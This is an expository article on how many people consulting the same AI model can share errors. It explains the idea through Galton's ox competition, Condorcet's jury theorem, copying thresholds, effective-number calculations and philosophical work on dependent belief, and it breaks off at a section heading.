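# Independence of conclusions among people who use the same AI model

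## What it means for many people's conclusions to be independent

The conclusions of a group of people are independent when learning that one person got a question wrong does not change the probability that another person did. Averages, majority votes and expert consensus all rely on this property, since a second opinion adds little if it was bound to contain the same mistake as the first. A shared adviser, meaning a single source that many people consult about the same question, can weaken independence without anyone noticing. AI models such as ChatGPT are now shared advisers to a very large number of people.

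In a hypothetical town that will soon vote on a bypass, a thousand residents each ask the same model whether the new road would relieve traffic in the centre, and by how much. The answer looks fair. It weighs the minutes saved against the cost, the noise and two years of construction, contains no false figures, and makes no recommendation. The residents read it carefully. Some ask for more detail, some reject part of it, and all make up their own minds. But the answer does not mention that new roads tend to attract new journeys, which fill some of the freed space. None of the residents thinks of this, so they all expect too much relief.

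An examiner who read one resident's conversation with the model would find nothing wrong. The resident understood the answer, questioned it where there was reason to, and probably knows more about the bypass than before. Forgetting one consideration is ordinary. The problem appears only when the examiner compares many records and finds the same gap in each. Without the model, plenty of residents would also have overlooked the new journeys, but a retired road engineer or someone who watched the last new road fill up might have remembered them, and the others would have overlooked different things. An examiner can compute individual-level measures, such as accuracy and willingness to override the AI, for one person at a time, but the sameness of errors is a population-level measure that requires comparing people.

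### Galton's ox

The usual example of how accurate a crowd can be is a weight-judging competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton described in *Vox Populi* (1907). Competitors paid sixpence for a card, on which they wrote what they thought a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. Some were butchers and farmers experienced at judging cattle, while others, Galton supposed, relied on what they had picked up and on their own fancies. Galton discarded thirteen defective or illegible cards and ranked the other 787 guesses. The middle guess was within 1 per cent of the true weight.

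The real result was better than the published one. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found small slips of copying. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, the middle guess was 1,208, and the mean of all the guesses was 1,197 exactly. Only one competitor had written that number. About half of them missed by 35 pounds or more. (Hitting the weight to the pound took some luck. With guesses that scattered, even an ideal crowd of this size should expect to be a couple of pounds off.)

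An average can be much more accurate than the guesses that go into it because their errors can offset each other. If one competitor writes 1,150 and another writes 1,240, the average is 1,195, and the error of one makes up for most of the error of the other. Over hundreds of cards, the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel out. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), a paper sceptical of the idea in its title, calls this the first explanation that comes to mind. It requires the errors to fall on both sides of the truth, which a large crowd does not guarantee.

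Suppose a man known for judging cattle had stood at the gate of the show and privately told each competitor that this breed weighs sixty pounds more than it appears to, and suppose he was wrong. The competitors would still examine the ox and disagree about its weight, but each would add sixty pounds. The guesses would be as widely spread as before, but their mean would rise to 1,257 pounds, and ten thousand more guesses would not bring it down. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of AI models as forecasters, makes the general point that correlated errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Galton seems to have had this in mind when he remarked that the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like".

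The definition of independence concerns errors, not simply opinions, and *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) explains why in detail. Two competent jurors will usually agree because both respond to whether the defendant is guilty. That link is desirable, but any other link between them is harmful. In the paper's example, sunny weather makes every juror see the good in the defendant. Even someone who already knows that the defendant is innocent can then learn about one juror's vote from another's, because a vote to acquit suggests sunny weather, which would sway both jurors.

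Votes can be dependent even when they do not affect one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry on the formal conditions under which larger groups decide better, describes it as a tempting mistake to assume otherwise. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it does not remove the causes their votes have in common. The entry lists shared evidence, such as a witness report; shared influences on perspective, such as a common set of concepts or a common method; and shared circumstances, such as noise or heat. An AI model's answer can supply both evidence and perspective, since it contains facts and the headings under which to weigh them. If one person who relied on the answer overlooked a relevant fact, the answer is more likely to have omitted it, and others who relied on the same answer are more likely to have overlooked it too.

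### Diversity, accuracy and autonomy

Independence is different from diversity. The man at the gate ruins the average of the guesses while leaving them as diverse as before, so a wide spread of answers doesn't prove that they are independent. Independent answers can also be close together. If a hundred people each measure a table with their own tape, their results will differ by only a few millimetres, yet their errors may be unrelated. People confuse the two ideas partly because many writers say "diversity" when they mean that people err in different ways. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which studies groups of language models as forecasters, defines error-pattern diversity as weakly correlated errors and distinguishes it from "mere spread among the estimates".

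Independence is also separate from accuracy, and people can lose one while gaining the other, for example through discussion. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) recount in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* that averaging the consensus estimates of small groups that have discussed a question is more accurate than averaging the guesses of people who never met, and that the individual members become more accurate as well. Group members influence each other, but they also bring facts and objections that the others lacked, and the final average still covers several groups. When the researchers had language models deliberate in the same way, groups of copies of a single model gained nothing, which fits the idea that discussion helps when the participants have different things to contribute.

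Consulting a model is only partly like taking part in a discussion. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) distinguish the wisdom of crowds, where someone aggregates independent judgments from people who barely interact, from collective intelligence, which arises when people collaborate and adjust to one another. The thousand residents fit neither description well. Their judgments have a common source, but they never hear each other's objections, so the retired engineer has no one to tell about the last road.

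Independence is also different from personal autonomy, which means that people decide for themselves and could have decided otherwise. The residents had full autonomy. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses the loss of agency and the loss of variety together. People come to feel that they cannot send an email without having an AI check it, and meanwhile everyone's ideas grow more alike. Both may be happening, but either can happen without the other. Imagine a thousand people who each obey a different uncle. They have given up much of their autonomy, but their errors are about as independent as their uncles' errors. Advice on keeping a critical distance from AI is mostly about autonomy. People can follow it fully and still all miss the same consideration, because it is hard to think critically about something that never came up.

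One observation in the essay still holds after the separation. According to the essay, a model that steers its advice by a single moral aim, such as long-term well-being, has a moral commitment built in, and its users take on that commitment "without ever making it". The worry therefore extends to questions of value, where there may be no correct answer to check anyone's conclusions against.

### Alike in words, in conclusions, in errors

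Much of the public talk about AI making people the same is about prose. Similar prose is a real phenomenon. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review studies reporting falling stylistic variety on the discussion site Reddit and in scientific writing, and narrower variation in college essays that a model wrote. Their review treats language, perspective and reasoning under separate heads, which is the right instinct, although it also holds that differences of expression reflect deeper differences of thought. Often they do. Still, two residents can ask a model to polish their letters to the council, one for the bypass and one against, and the letters will come out in the same smooth style with opposite conclusions. And two neighbours who have both read the model's answer can write, each in their own clumsy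 way, that the road will cut traffic by a fifth. A comparison of texts would raise the alarm over the letters and pass the neighbours. (Reasoning can also grow alike while conclusions stay apart, if people work from the same list of considerations and weigh them differently.)

Convergence is a decrease in how much people's conclusions differ, whether they move toward the truth or away from it. If a thousand people ask a model what year a bridge opened and it answers correctly, they converge completely and no errors remain. Homogenization is convergence that comes from a common influence and leaves people with the same errors or omissions.

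Consulting the same model can make people's guesses more accurate on average while making the mean of those guesses less accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bypass will cut traffic in the centre by 5 per cent. Without the model, residents guess anything from a huge fall to a rise. They miss by 20 percentage points on average, but because they err in both directions, their mean guess is a fall of 9 per cent, which is only 4 points off. After consulting the model, they all guess a fall of between 15 and 25 per cent, with a mean of 20. The average miss shrinks to 15 points, but the mean guess is now also 15 points off.

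Whether people become more alike is a separate question from whether the crowd becomes less accurate, and the answers can come in any combination. In the bridge example, people become more alike and the crowd becomes more accurate. At the cattle show with the man at the gate, people are no more alike than before, but the crowd becomes less accurate. In the town, people become more alike and are on average a little more accurate individually, but the crowd becomes less accurate. When nobody knows the right answer, a fall in spread alone can't show whether the crowd has become more or less accurate. This is a persistent problem for anyone measuring convergence across users.

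### Older shared sources

These problems existed before AI. A textbook with a missing chapter can leave a generation of students with the same gap in their knowledge, and readers of one newspaper have always shared its blind spots. Spiro draws parallels with fields planted with a single crop variety, which one disease can wipe out, and with banks that rely on the same risk models, so that their holdings look diversified until they all fail together. The banks are perhaps the closest match to the town, since an inspector could visit any one of them and find it carefully using a respectable model.

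A shared AI model differs from a shared newspaper mainly in how easy it is to see that the source is shared. Newspaper readers know that others read the same column, so when five friends make the same point, a listener can fairly easily guess that they all read it and count them as one voice. The column is also public and fixed, so a critic can point out what it omits, and the correction can reach the same readers. A model answers in private and tailors each answer to the person's question. According to the LessWrong essay, each exchange might feel special although the same models are behind them all. Five friends who consulted the same model separately may well mistake their agreement for five independent findings. No outsider can look through all the answers, and readers have trouble tracing a claim to its origin because each answer merges many sources.

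A textbook also covers only its own subject, whereas people will ask a model almost anything. That includes small local questions that nobody has published anything about, such as the weight of the ox in Galton's competition. People used to make their own, different mistakes on such questions.

Like a talkative neighbour, the model can explain, take questions and answer objections. But a neighbour reaches only a few dozen people, and the next street has another neighbour with different preoccupations. A neighbour who hears a good objection may also repeat it to the next visitor, whereas a user who gets a model to change its answer has usually changed only that one conversation, and the next user starts from the original answer.

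Every copy of a newspaper is identical, while a model's answers vary with the wording of the question and to some degree by chance. A user can also ask a model what its answer left out, which no one can do with a printed page. If the substance of the answers varies, a model might homogenize its users less than a popular newspaper does, but if only the wording varies, the variety mostly hides the common source. Finding out which is the case requires comparing many answers to the same question.

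ChatGPT has a larger audience than any newspaper. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put it at 1.2 billion weekly users, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. The number of distinct people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, which said the company counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts or two devices could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses that method.

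Knowing exactly how many people use a model would reveal little about whether their conclusions on a particular question are independent, since most of them ask it about different things. The relevant number is how many of the people whose judgments are being combined have consulted the same model on that question. On a jury, a hiring committee or a panel of three reviewers, two can be enough to make the judgments less independent.

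## The mathematics of a crowd with one shared adviser

If three reviewers each get six of the same ten yes-or-no questions right and settle every question by majority vote, the group can score anywhere from four to nine. It scores nine if exactly two reviewers are right on nine of the questions and all three miss the tenth. It scores four if all three are right on the same four questions and only one is right on each of the other six. If the reviewers always give identical answers, the group scores six, like each of its members, and if their errors are unrelated, it scores about six and a half on average.

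Predicting the group's accuracy requires the joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination of right and wrong answers across all three reviewers. The joint distribution also determines each reviewer's accuracy, but many joint distributions give the same individual accuracies, so even knowing those perfectly is not enough to predict the group's. Independence is a feature of the joint distribution, so tests of one person at a time cannot reveal it.

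Dependence can also help. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, consider two beliefs that are each right 80 per cent of the time. If harm follows only when both are wrong, it occurs 4 per cent of the time when the errors are independent and 20 per cent of the time when they always coincide. If harm follows when either is wrong, it occurs 36 per cent of the time when the errors are independent and 20 per cent when they always coincide, so dependence reduces harm. A second medical opinion is like the first case. Two engineers who each design half of a bridge are like the second, because a mistake in either half is enough to cause failure, and fewer bridges fail if both engineers make their mistakes on the same ones.

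Shared errors usually harm voting and averaging, as they do a second opinion, and accuracy alone can mislead. When Beaumaster and Schrater had three observers running the same language model judge a teammate, the error rate fell from 32 per cent with the weakest model to 11 per cent with the strongest, but the chance that all three were wrong fell only from 16 to 9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 0.15 per cent. According to Spiro, research on language models as forecasters has concentrated on accuracy and given little attention to how errors correlate across models.

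### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest result about voting crowds in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and the members err independently. Condorcet's theorem is that as the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), with a probability that approaches 1.

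Take 101 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about five. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, a shortfall about twice the typical variation. That happens about 2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. When members are more competent, a smaller group is enough. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) points out that if each member is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of thirteen members is right more than 99 per cent of the time. If each member is right less than half the time, the majority approaches certain error as the group grows.

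The theorem does not require the voters to be people. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) apply it to someone who puts one question to several AI systems. Twenty independent advisers, each right 90 per cent of the time, would give a correct majority more than 99.999 per cent of the time. Sasahara et al. add that real AI advisers are rarely independent.

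Hardly anyone believes that an electorate of millions is infallible, so at least one of the jury theorems' assumptions must usually be false, and independence is the most obvious candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems suggests reading results of this kind as arguments against their own premises.

### Half the crowd copies the model

The 101 people now gain access to a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. Half of them adopt its answer whatever they would have concluded themselves, and the rest keep reaching their own conclusions. Those who copy the model are right 80 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, so average individual accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent.

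The majority's accuracy falls from 98 to 80 per cent, because in practice the majority now gives the same answer as the model. When the model is right, the fifty or so people who copy it need only one more correct vote from everyone else. When it is wrong, nearly everyone else would have to be right to outvote them.

If 101 people were each right 70 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would almost never be wrong. The gap between that figure and the 80 per cent they actually achieve is the dependence penalty: the accuracy a voting group would have if its members erred independently, minus the accuracy it has. Here it is 20 percentage points. (The fall from 98 to 80 is a different comparison, between the crowd with the model and the crowd without it.)

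Half is far more copying than it takes. Let c be the share of people who copy. When the model is wrong, only the others can be right, and a fraction p of them are, so correct votes make up (1 − c)p of the total. In a large crowd the majority survives the model's mistake if this is more than one half. Rearranging (1 − c)p > 1/2 gives

c < 1 − 1/(2p).

For p = 0.6 the limit is one sixth, or about 17 people out of 101. In a crowd this small the change is gradual, because luck still decides some of the votes:

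| People who copy | Average individual accuracy | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 17 | 63% | 90% |
| 30 | 66% | 81% |
| 50 | 70% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

The share of people who must copy the model for it to control the vote does not depend on the model's accuracy. It is still one sixth for a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, and accuracy only affects how often that control produces a wrong result. A group of more competent people can tolerate more copying, about 29 per cent if they are right 70 per cent of the time and 44 per cent if they are right 90 per cent of the time, but the limit is always below one half. People can also agree with the model without copying it. Someone who answers independently and is right 60 per cent of the time will agree with a model that is right 80 per cent of the time on 56 per cent of questions.

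Researchers worked out this arithmetic long before language models, for the case of an opinion leader whom voters follow with some fixed probability. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, gave the model its standard form. In an earlier example from Grofman and colleagues, the voters and the leader are each right 60 per cent of the time, and each voter follows the leader with probability one fifth. Because the leader is as accurate as the voters, copying doesn't change any voter's accuracy, and testing individuals would show no difference. But one fifth is over the limit of one sixth, so the accuracy of a large crowd's majority drops from near certainty to 60 per cent.

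Real questions often have more than two possible answers, and people differ in ability. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to any finite number of options and to voters of unequal competence, including some who are usually wrong. The limit on followers depends on d, the gap between average support for the correct answer and for its strongest rival before anyone listens to the leader. The vote still comes out right when the leader is wrong if fewer than d/(1 + d) of the voters follow. With two options, d is 2p − 1 and the limit is again 1 − 1/(2p). A tempting wrong answer makes d small, which lowers the limit. If 40 per cent of people would find the right answer unaided and 30 per cent would choose the tempting one, a model that gives the tempting answer can swing the vote to it once about 9 per cent of people copy the model.

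Copying is not harmless below the limit either, because it means that more voters are needed for the same reliability. From the bound that Karge and colleagues derive, about 150 voters who are right 60 per cent of the time are enough to guarantee a correct result 95 per cent of the time if nobody copies. With 10 per cent copying the number is about 940, and with 15 per cent it is about 15,000. (The bound is generous, and fewer voters would usually do, but the steepness of the increase is real.)

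The analysis so far treats the amount of copying as given. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, make it depend on how reliable the leader is, which seems right, since people consult a source more when it has served them well. If voters know exactly how accurate they and the leader are, a rational voter who disagrees with the leader goes with whichever is more often right. When the leader is slightly less accurate than the voters, they all ignore the leader, and the majority in a large group is almost always right. A small improvement that makes the leader more accurate than the voters leads them all to follow, and this can make the majority much less accurate, because it is then right only as often as the leader.

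Few people are that calculating, so Cato and Inoue also try a softer version in which voters are right 55 per cent of the time. A leader who is right 80 per cent of the time has 20 per cent of them following, and a leader who is right 60 per cent of the time has only 5 per cent. The limit on followers for such voters is 9 per cent, so a large crowd does better with the worse leader. These shares of followers are assumed, not measured, and the paradox depends on the crowd being large. Working through the example shows that the two leaders give about the same result with a hundred voters, and that smaller groups do better with the better leader. The paradox also disappears once nearly everybody follows, because the crowd is then exactly as accurate as its leader and improves when the leader does.

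### Causes in common

A model's answer is only one possible shared cause of people's errors. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, represents all such causes with a single variable S. Given S, each person is right with probability p(S), and their errors are independent of one another. In a very large crowd, the share of correct votes approaches p(S), so the majority is wrong on exactly the questions where p(S) is below one half, and adding voters cannot change that.

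In the crowd where half the people copy, p(S) is 0.8 when the model is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. The model is wrong on a fifth of questions, and p(S) is below one half on those, so the majority of a large crowd is right on about 80 per cent of questions. If only a tenth of the people copy, p(S) is 0.64 when the model is right and 0.54 when it is wrong. Both are above one half, so the majority of a large enough crowd is almost always right, though its members' errors are still correlated.

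*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes jurors who respond to the same body of evidence and have no other access to the facts. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually less than one. If the standard for "beyond reasonable doubt" is strict, it may be impossible for any number of jurors to meet it. The same limit applies to people who have nothing to go on except the same answer from a model.

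Condorcet's jury theorem requires jurors to err independently and to be right more often than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains why holding common causes fixed doesn't quite satisfy both conditions. The remaining errors are independent only if every common cause is held fixed, including any lying witness, but with a lying witness held fixed, jurors are no longer right more often than wrong. The entry therefore weakens the second condition. Jurors may be incompetent on some questions, as long as competence a given distance above one half is at least as common as competence the same distance below it. Under this condition, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) put it, "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The accuracy of large groups levels off at the chance that the shared facts favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side.

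The theorem compares crowds of different sizes under the same common causes, but a newly popular model changes those causes. A thousand people who consult the model can therefore do worse than a hundred who do not, without contradicting the theorem.

Krishna Ladha's 1992 theorem, as Karge and colleagues summarise it, allows pairs of votes to be correlated but limits the average correlation. Correlation alone does not determine how often a majority errs, because it can come from shared good luck or shared bad luck. In the half-copying crowd, individuals are right 70 per cent of the time, the correlation between any two votes is about 0.19, and the majority is wrong on one question in five. Suppose another crowd gets a useful hint on 36 per cent of questions. Its members are right 97 per cent of the time with the hint and 55 per cent of the time without it. They too are right about 70 per cent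 of the time overall, with a correlation of about 0.19. But because each member is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, the majority is almost always right if the crowd is large.

### Averages and the effective number

Many questions ask for a quantity, and there the usual way of combining answers is to average them. The basic identity is the diversity prediction theorem, which Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, credit to the social scientist Scott Page:

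(error of the average)² = average of (individual error)² − variance of the estimates.

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, and Page calls it diversity. The identity follows from algebra and holds for any set of numbers. The earlier guesses of 1,150 and 1,240 pounds for Galton's ox had a mean 2 pounds too low. Their errors are 47 and 43 pounds, so the average squared error is 2,029. Each guess lies 45 pounds from their mean, so the variance is 2,025. The average squared error exceeds the variance by 4, which is the square of the mean's 2-pound error. If the false tip added sixty pounds to both guesses, the variance would still be 2,025, but the average squared error would be 5,389 and the mean would be 58 pounds too high.

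According to Becker and colleagues, the theorem implies that a loss of diversity makes a crowd less accurate only if individual error stays the same, which it generally does not. People often leave out this condition when they cite the theorem. In Becker and colleagues' counterexample, everyone in a group learns the group's average and adopts it. Diversity falls to zero, but the average does not change, so the crowd is exactly as accurate as before and the individuals are more accurate on average. A shared model likewise reduces both individual error and diversity, and the theorem alone does not determine which falls by more.

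To find out, it helps to know how much the errors have in common. Suppose that n people have errors of the same typical size s, and that the error correlation between any two of them is r. (The typical size is the standard deviation, or SD, the square root of the average squared error when errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth.) When their estimates are averaged, the variance of the result is

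(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

Without correlation it would be s²/n. The effective number is the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as precise as that of the actual crowd, and setting the two variances equal gives

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. In an example from Aksu, a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 is worth about ten independent members. For votes, the formula describes only how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, not how often the majority is wrong. For example, when a tenth of a very large crowd copies the 80 per cent model, the effective number never exceeds about 147, but the majority is always right.

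Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity with independent errors of SD 10. The error of their average has an SD of 10/√100 = 1.0. Now suppose they all consult a model whose error has an SD of 5 and is the same for everyone who asks a given question. Each person settles on the midpoint between their own estimate and the model's.

This greatly reduces each individual's error. Half of their own error has an SD of 5, and half of the model's has an SD of 2.5. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the individual error is √(25 + 6.25), or about 5.6, down from 10. But averaging a hundred such answers reduces only the part that differs between people. That part shrinks from 5 to 0.5, while the model's contribution stays at 2.5. The crowd's error is therefore √(0.25 + 6.25), or about 2.5, up from 1.0.

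The shared error accounts for 6.25 of the 31.25 units of individual variance, so the correlation between people's errors is 0.2. The 100 people are therefore equivalent to 100/(1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 4.8, independent people. Recruiting more people would not help, because the crowd's error would still be 2.5 with a million.

If anything, these people trust the model too little, so this result should not be attributed to laziness or excessive trust. To minimise their own error, each person should give the model 80 per cent of the weight, which would reduce that error to about 4.5. If they all do so, the crowd's error rises to 4.0. To minimise the error of the crowd's average, each should give the model less than 4 per cent. Training people in when to rely on AI would not close this gap between what is best for the individual and what is best for the crowd, as long as the training aims at individual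 accuracy.

### When sharing a model helps

This example makes the model look worse than it should, because it assumes that people's errors would be independent without it. In reality, people share misconceptions even without AI. Suppose instead that each of the 100 people has an error made up of a shared part with an SD of 6 and an individual part with an SD of 8. The combined SD is √(36 + 64) = 10, so each person is as accurate as in the previous example. But the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.36 before they use the model, and the error in the average of all 100 answers has an SD of 6.1.

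They consult the same model and meet it halfway as before, and its error is unrelated to theirs. Their shared error shrinks from 6 to 3 and their own from 8 to 4, and they take on 2.5 from the model. The results are as follows, beside those of the independent crowd:

| | Independent people | People with a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Individual error, before and after | 10 → 5.6 | 10 → 5.6 |
| Error correlation, before and after | 0 → 0.20 | 0.36 → 0.49 |
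| Effective number, before and after | 100 → 4.8 | 2.7 → 2.0 |
| Error of the average, before and after | 1.0 → 2.5 | 6.1 → 3.9 |

Individuals in the two crowds are equally accurate at the start and equally accurate at the end, and both crowds become more correlated. Yet one crowd's average gets much worse, while the other's improves by more than a third. The crowd that improves started with an error that all its members shared, in the same direction. The model gave them a new shared error but diluted the larger old one. Their effective number still falls because it compares the crowd with independent judges as accurate as its current members, who are more accurate than they were at the start. A crowd with a low effective number would gain little from adding more people of the same kind, but its average can still be good.

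Whether the advice helps depends on how the model's error compares with the unaided average's, not a typical person's. Let C be the error of the unaided average, M the model's error, and w the weight everyone gives the model. If the model's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, the advice makes the average worse when M is greater than C × √((2 − w)/w). At half weight, this threshold is about 1.7 times the crowd's error. The model's error was five times the crowd's in the independent crowd, and smaller than the crowd's in the one with the shared error.

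If the model is more accurate than the unaided average, consulting it cannot make the average worse, whatever weight people give it. This holds even if the model reproduces people's misconceptions, because the typical error of a blend of two estimates is never larger than the larger of their typical errors. But the benefit may be small. If the model's error in the last example were always in the same direction as the people's shared error and proportional to it, the error of the average would fall only from 6.1 to 5.5. Such a pattern is plausible for a system that learned from what people wrote.

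A group's average estimate can improve while its vote gets worse. Becker and colleagues describe a team that estimates the cost of building some software to decide whether to build it or buy it for $100,000. Building is cheaper. After discussion, the mean estimate falls from $132,500 to $120,000, closer to the truth, but the share who would vote against building rises from 60 to 80 per cent. A shared model can have the same effect. Suppose the true cost is $90,000 and five managers estimate $70,000, $85,000, $95,000, $160,000 and $190,000. Three of the five correctly favour building. They ask a model, which replies $110,000, and each moves halfway towards that figure. The mean improves from $120,000 to $115,000, but the manager who estimated $95,000 is now at $102,500, so the majority votes against building.

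In votes, too, the benefit of a shared model depends on how accurate the group is without it. The majority of the 101 voters was right 98 per cent of the time unaided, so a model that is right 99 per cent of the time would help them only a little. Smaller groups lose less by following a model because their majorities are less accurate. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, it takes 17 people for the majority to match a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. A hiring panel of three such people would be right about 65 per cent of the time unaided and 80 per cent of the time if all three simply followed the model, so homogenization would benefit them.

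Some questions mislead most people. If each of the 101 people is right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, so a shared model can help. By the same arithmetic as before, once more than a sixth of a large crowd copies the model, the majority is right whenever the model is.

Most crowds face some questions that people tend to get right and others that they tend to get wrong. Suppose people are right 60 per cent of the time on seven questions in ten and 40 per cent of the time on the other three, and cannot tell which are which. Without a model, the majority of a large crowd is then right on 70 per cent of questions, whereas Condorcet's theorem would suggest nearly all of them. If half of these people copy a model that is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds of question, the majority is right on 80 per cent. But it now fails wherever the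 model does, including on some questions it used to get right.

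## What agreement among users of one model is worth as evidence

Suppose a thousand people each ask the same model whether a promise still binds after the person who received it has died. They get the argument that it mostly does not, since breaking it can no longer disappoint or harm anyone. The argument leaves out that people ask for promises about what happens after their death because they will not be there to insist on what they want. Nine hundred of the users think the argument over and agree. A newspaper columnist with no view on the question hears that they agree and wonders how much this should sway her.

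With the bypass, traffic counts would eventually show who was right. No count will settle the question about the promise. Philosophical and moral questions have no answer key, and the only outside check on a conclusion is often whether other thoughtful people reach it too. (Some philosophers think that moral questions have no true answers. The columnist then has a slightly different problem, which is whether the nine hundred would still agree after hearing what the model left out.)

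Anyone weighing agreement among users of one model needs to know how likely those users would have been to agree if the model's answer had been wrong, and can't learn this from the size of the majority.

### Followers who would agree anyway

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the basic argument in *Experts* (2001). He asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it makes sense to side with the one who has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same beliefs, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by hearing a follower.

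The proof uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A rational person who sees the evidence multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. Let H be the claim, M the event that the model asserts it, and U the event that a user accepts it. Goldman's argument, with a model in place of the guru, starts from this identity:

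P(M and U | H) / P(M and U | not H) = [P(M | H) / P(M | not H)] × [P(U | M, H) / P(U | M, not H)].

The first bracket measures the evidence from the model's answer alone, and the second measures what the user's agreement adds. A user who blindly follows the model accepts its answer with probability 1 whether it is true or false, so the second bracket equals 1 and the agreement adds no evidence.

A follower who accepts only 80 per cent of what the guru says, or only 40 per cent, also adds no evidence if they are as likely to accept a claim when it is false as when it is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The same applies to users who are sceptical of AI. If a user rejects six answers in ten because of their tone, or because they feel they should not trust a machine too often, their acceptance of the other four adds no evidence. A user's agreement adds evidence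 only if they reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

Goldman describes two ways in which a second believer can add evidence. The second believer can reach the conclusion without relying on the first, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or they can listen to the first believer's reasons, think of objections that the first believer never considered, and find that those objections fail. A model's users can do the second, but an onlooker should not assume that they have. Goldman rejected the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion to treat experts as independent unless there is evidence against it, because people who work in the same field very often share some influence even if they have not influenced each other.

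### What checking adds

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number. The main reason, as Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese overview of the debate, is that followers may have chosen well whom to follow. Townspeople who repeat a weather forecaster's prediction may know nothing about meteorology but know from experience that this forecaster is usually right, so a newcomer learns something from seeing whom they trust.

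That seems right about forecasters, and probably also about models when people ask for recipes or computer code, since they soon find out whether the answer worked. It helps much less with the promise. None of the nine hundred can have checked the model's record on moral questions, because nobody can say which ones it got right. They may trust it because it served them well elsewhere, but the columnist probably already knows that many people find it useful.

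*Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) uses an example to show why that prior knowledge matters. In a logic exam, Chad copies Beth's answer after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. The copied answer is some evidence that Beth is reliable for an onlooker who does not know what Chad thinks of her, but it adds nothing for one who does. Chad's good opinion of Beth would have been just as informative if he had missed the exam.

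The philosopher Jennifer Lackey defends dependent believers on other grounds. In a 2013 paper that Barnett discusses at length, she distinguishes people who parrot a source from people who rely on it autonomously, by assessing its reliability and staying alert to reasons for doubt. In her view, autonomous followers add support even when their belief rests entirely on the source. She thinks people who parrot it add none because they are irrational, so she sees no need for a separate rule that dependent opinions count for nothing.

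Barnett replies with an example that closely fits AI models. In it, millions of people tell the sex of a chicken by watching how it struts. The method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies it. Dawn watches the head movements instead, which works equally well. A chicken walks past, and the millions judge it to be male while Dawn judges it to be female. All of them are rational, all have good evidence for their method, and none has copied anyone else. Still, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because millions of faultless uses of one method count as only one piece of evidence.

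Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if an onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from opinions they had already taken into account. Chance can make an opinion unpredictable without making it informative. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. An onlooker who has seen Beth's answer can't predict Chad's with certainty, but seeing it would reveal only whether he rolled a six. Chance variation in a chatbot's answers is just as uninformative to an onlooker who already knows what the model usually answers.

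Lackey is right that people who check an answer add some support for it, and we can calculate how much. Suppose Beth is right on five questions in six, and Chad copies her answers but finds and corrects half of her mistakes. Beth's answer alone has an 83 per cent chance of being right. If Chad has checked it and still agrees, the chance is 91 per cent. If he had solved the problem separately and were as good as Beth, it would be 96 per cent. Agreement from a second checker who independently finds half of the mistakes Chad missed would raise the 91 per cent to 95, but it would stay at 91 if the second checker looked only where Chad had, however carefully.

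### Ten acceptances

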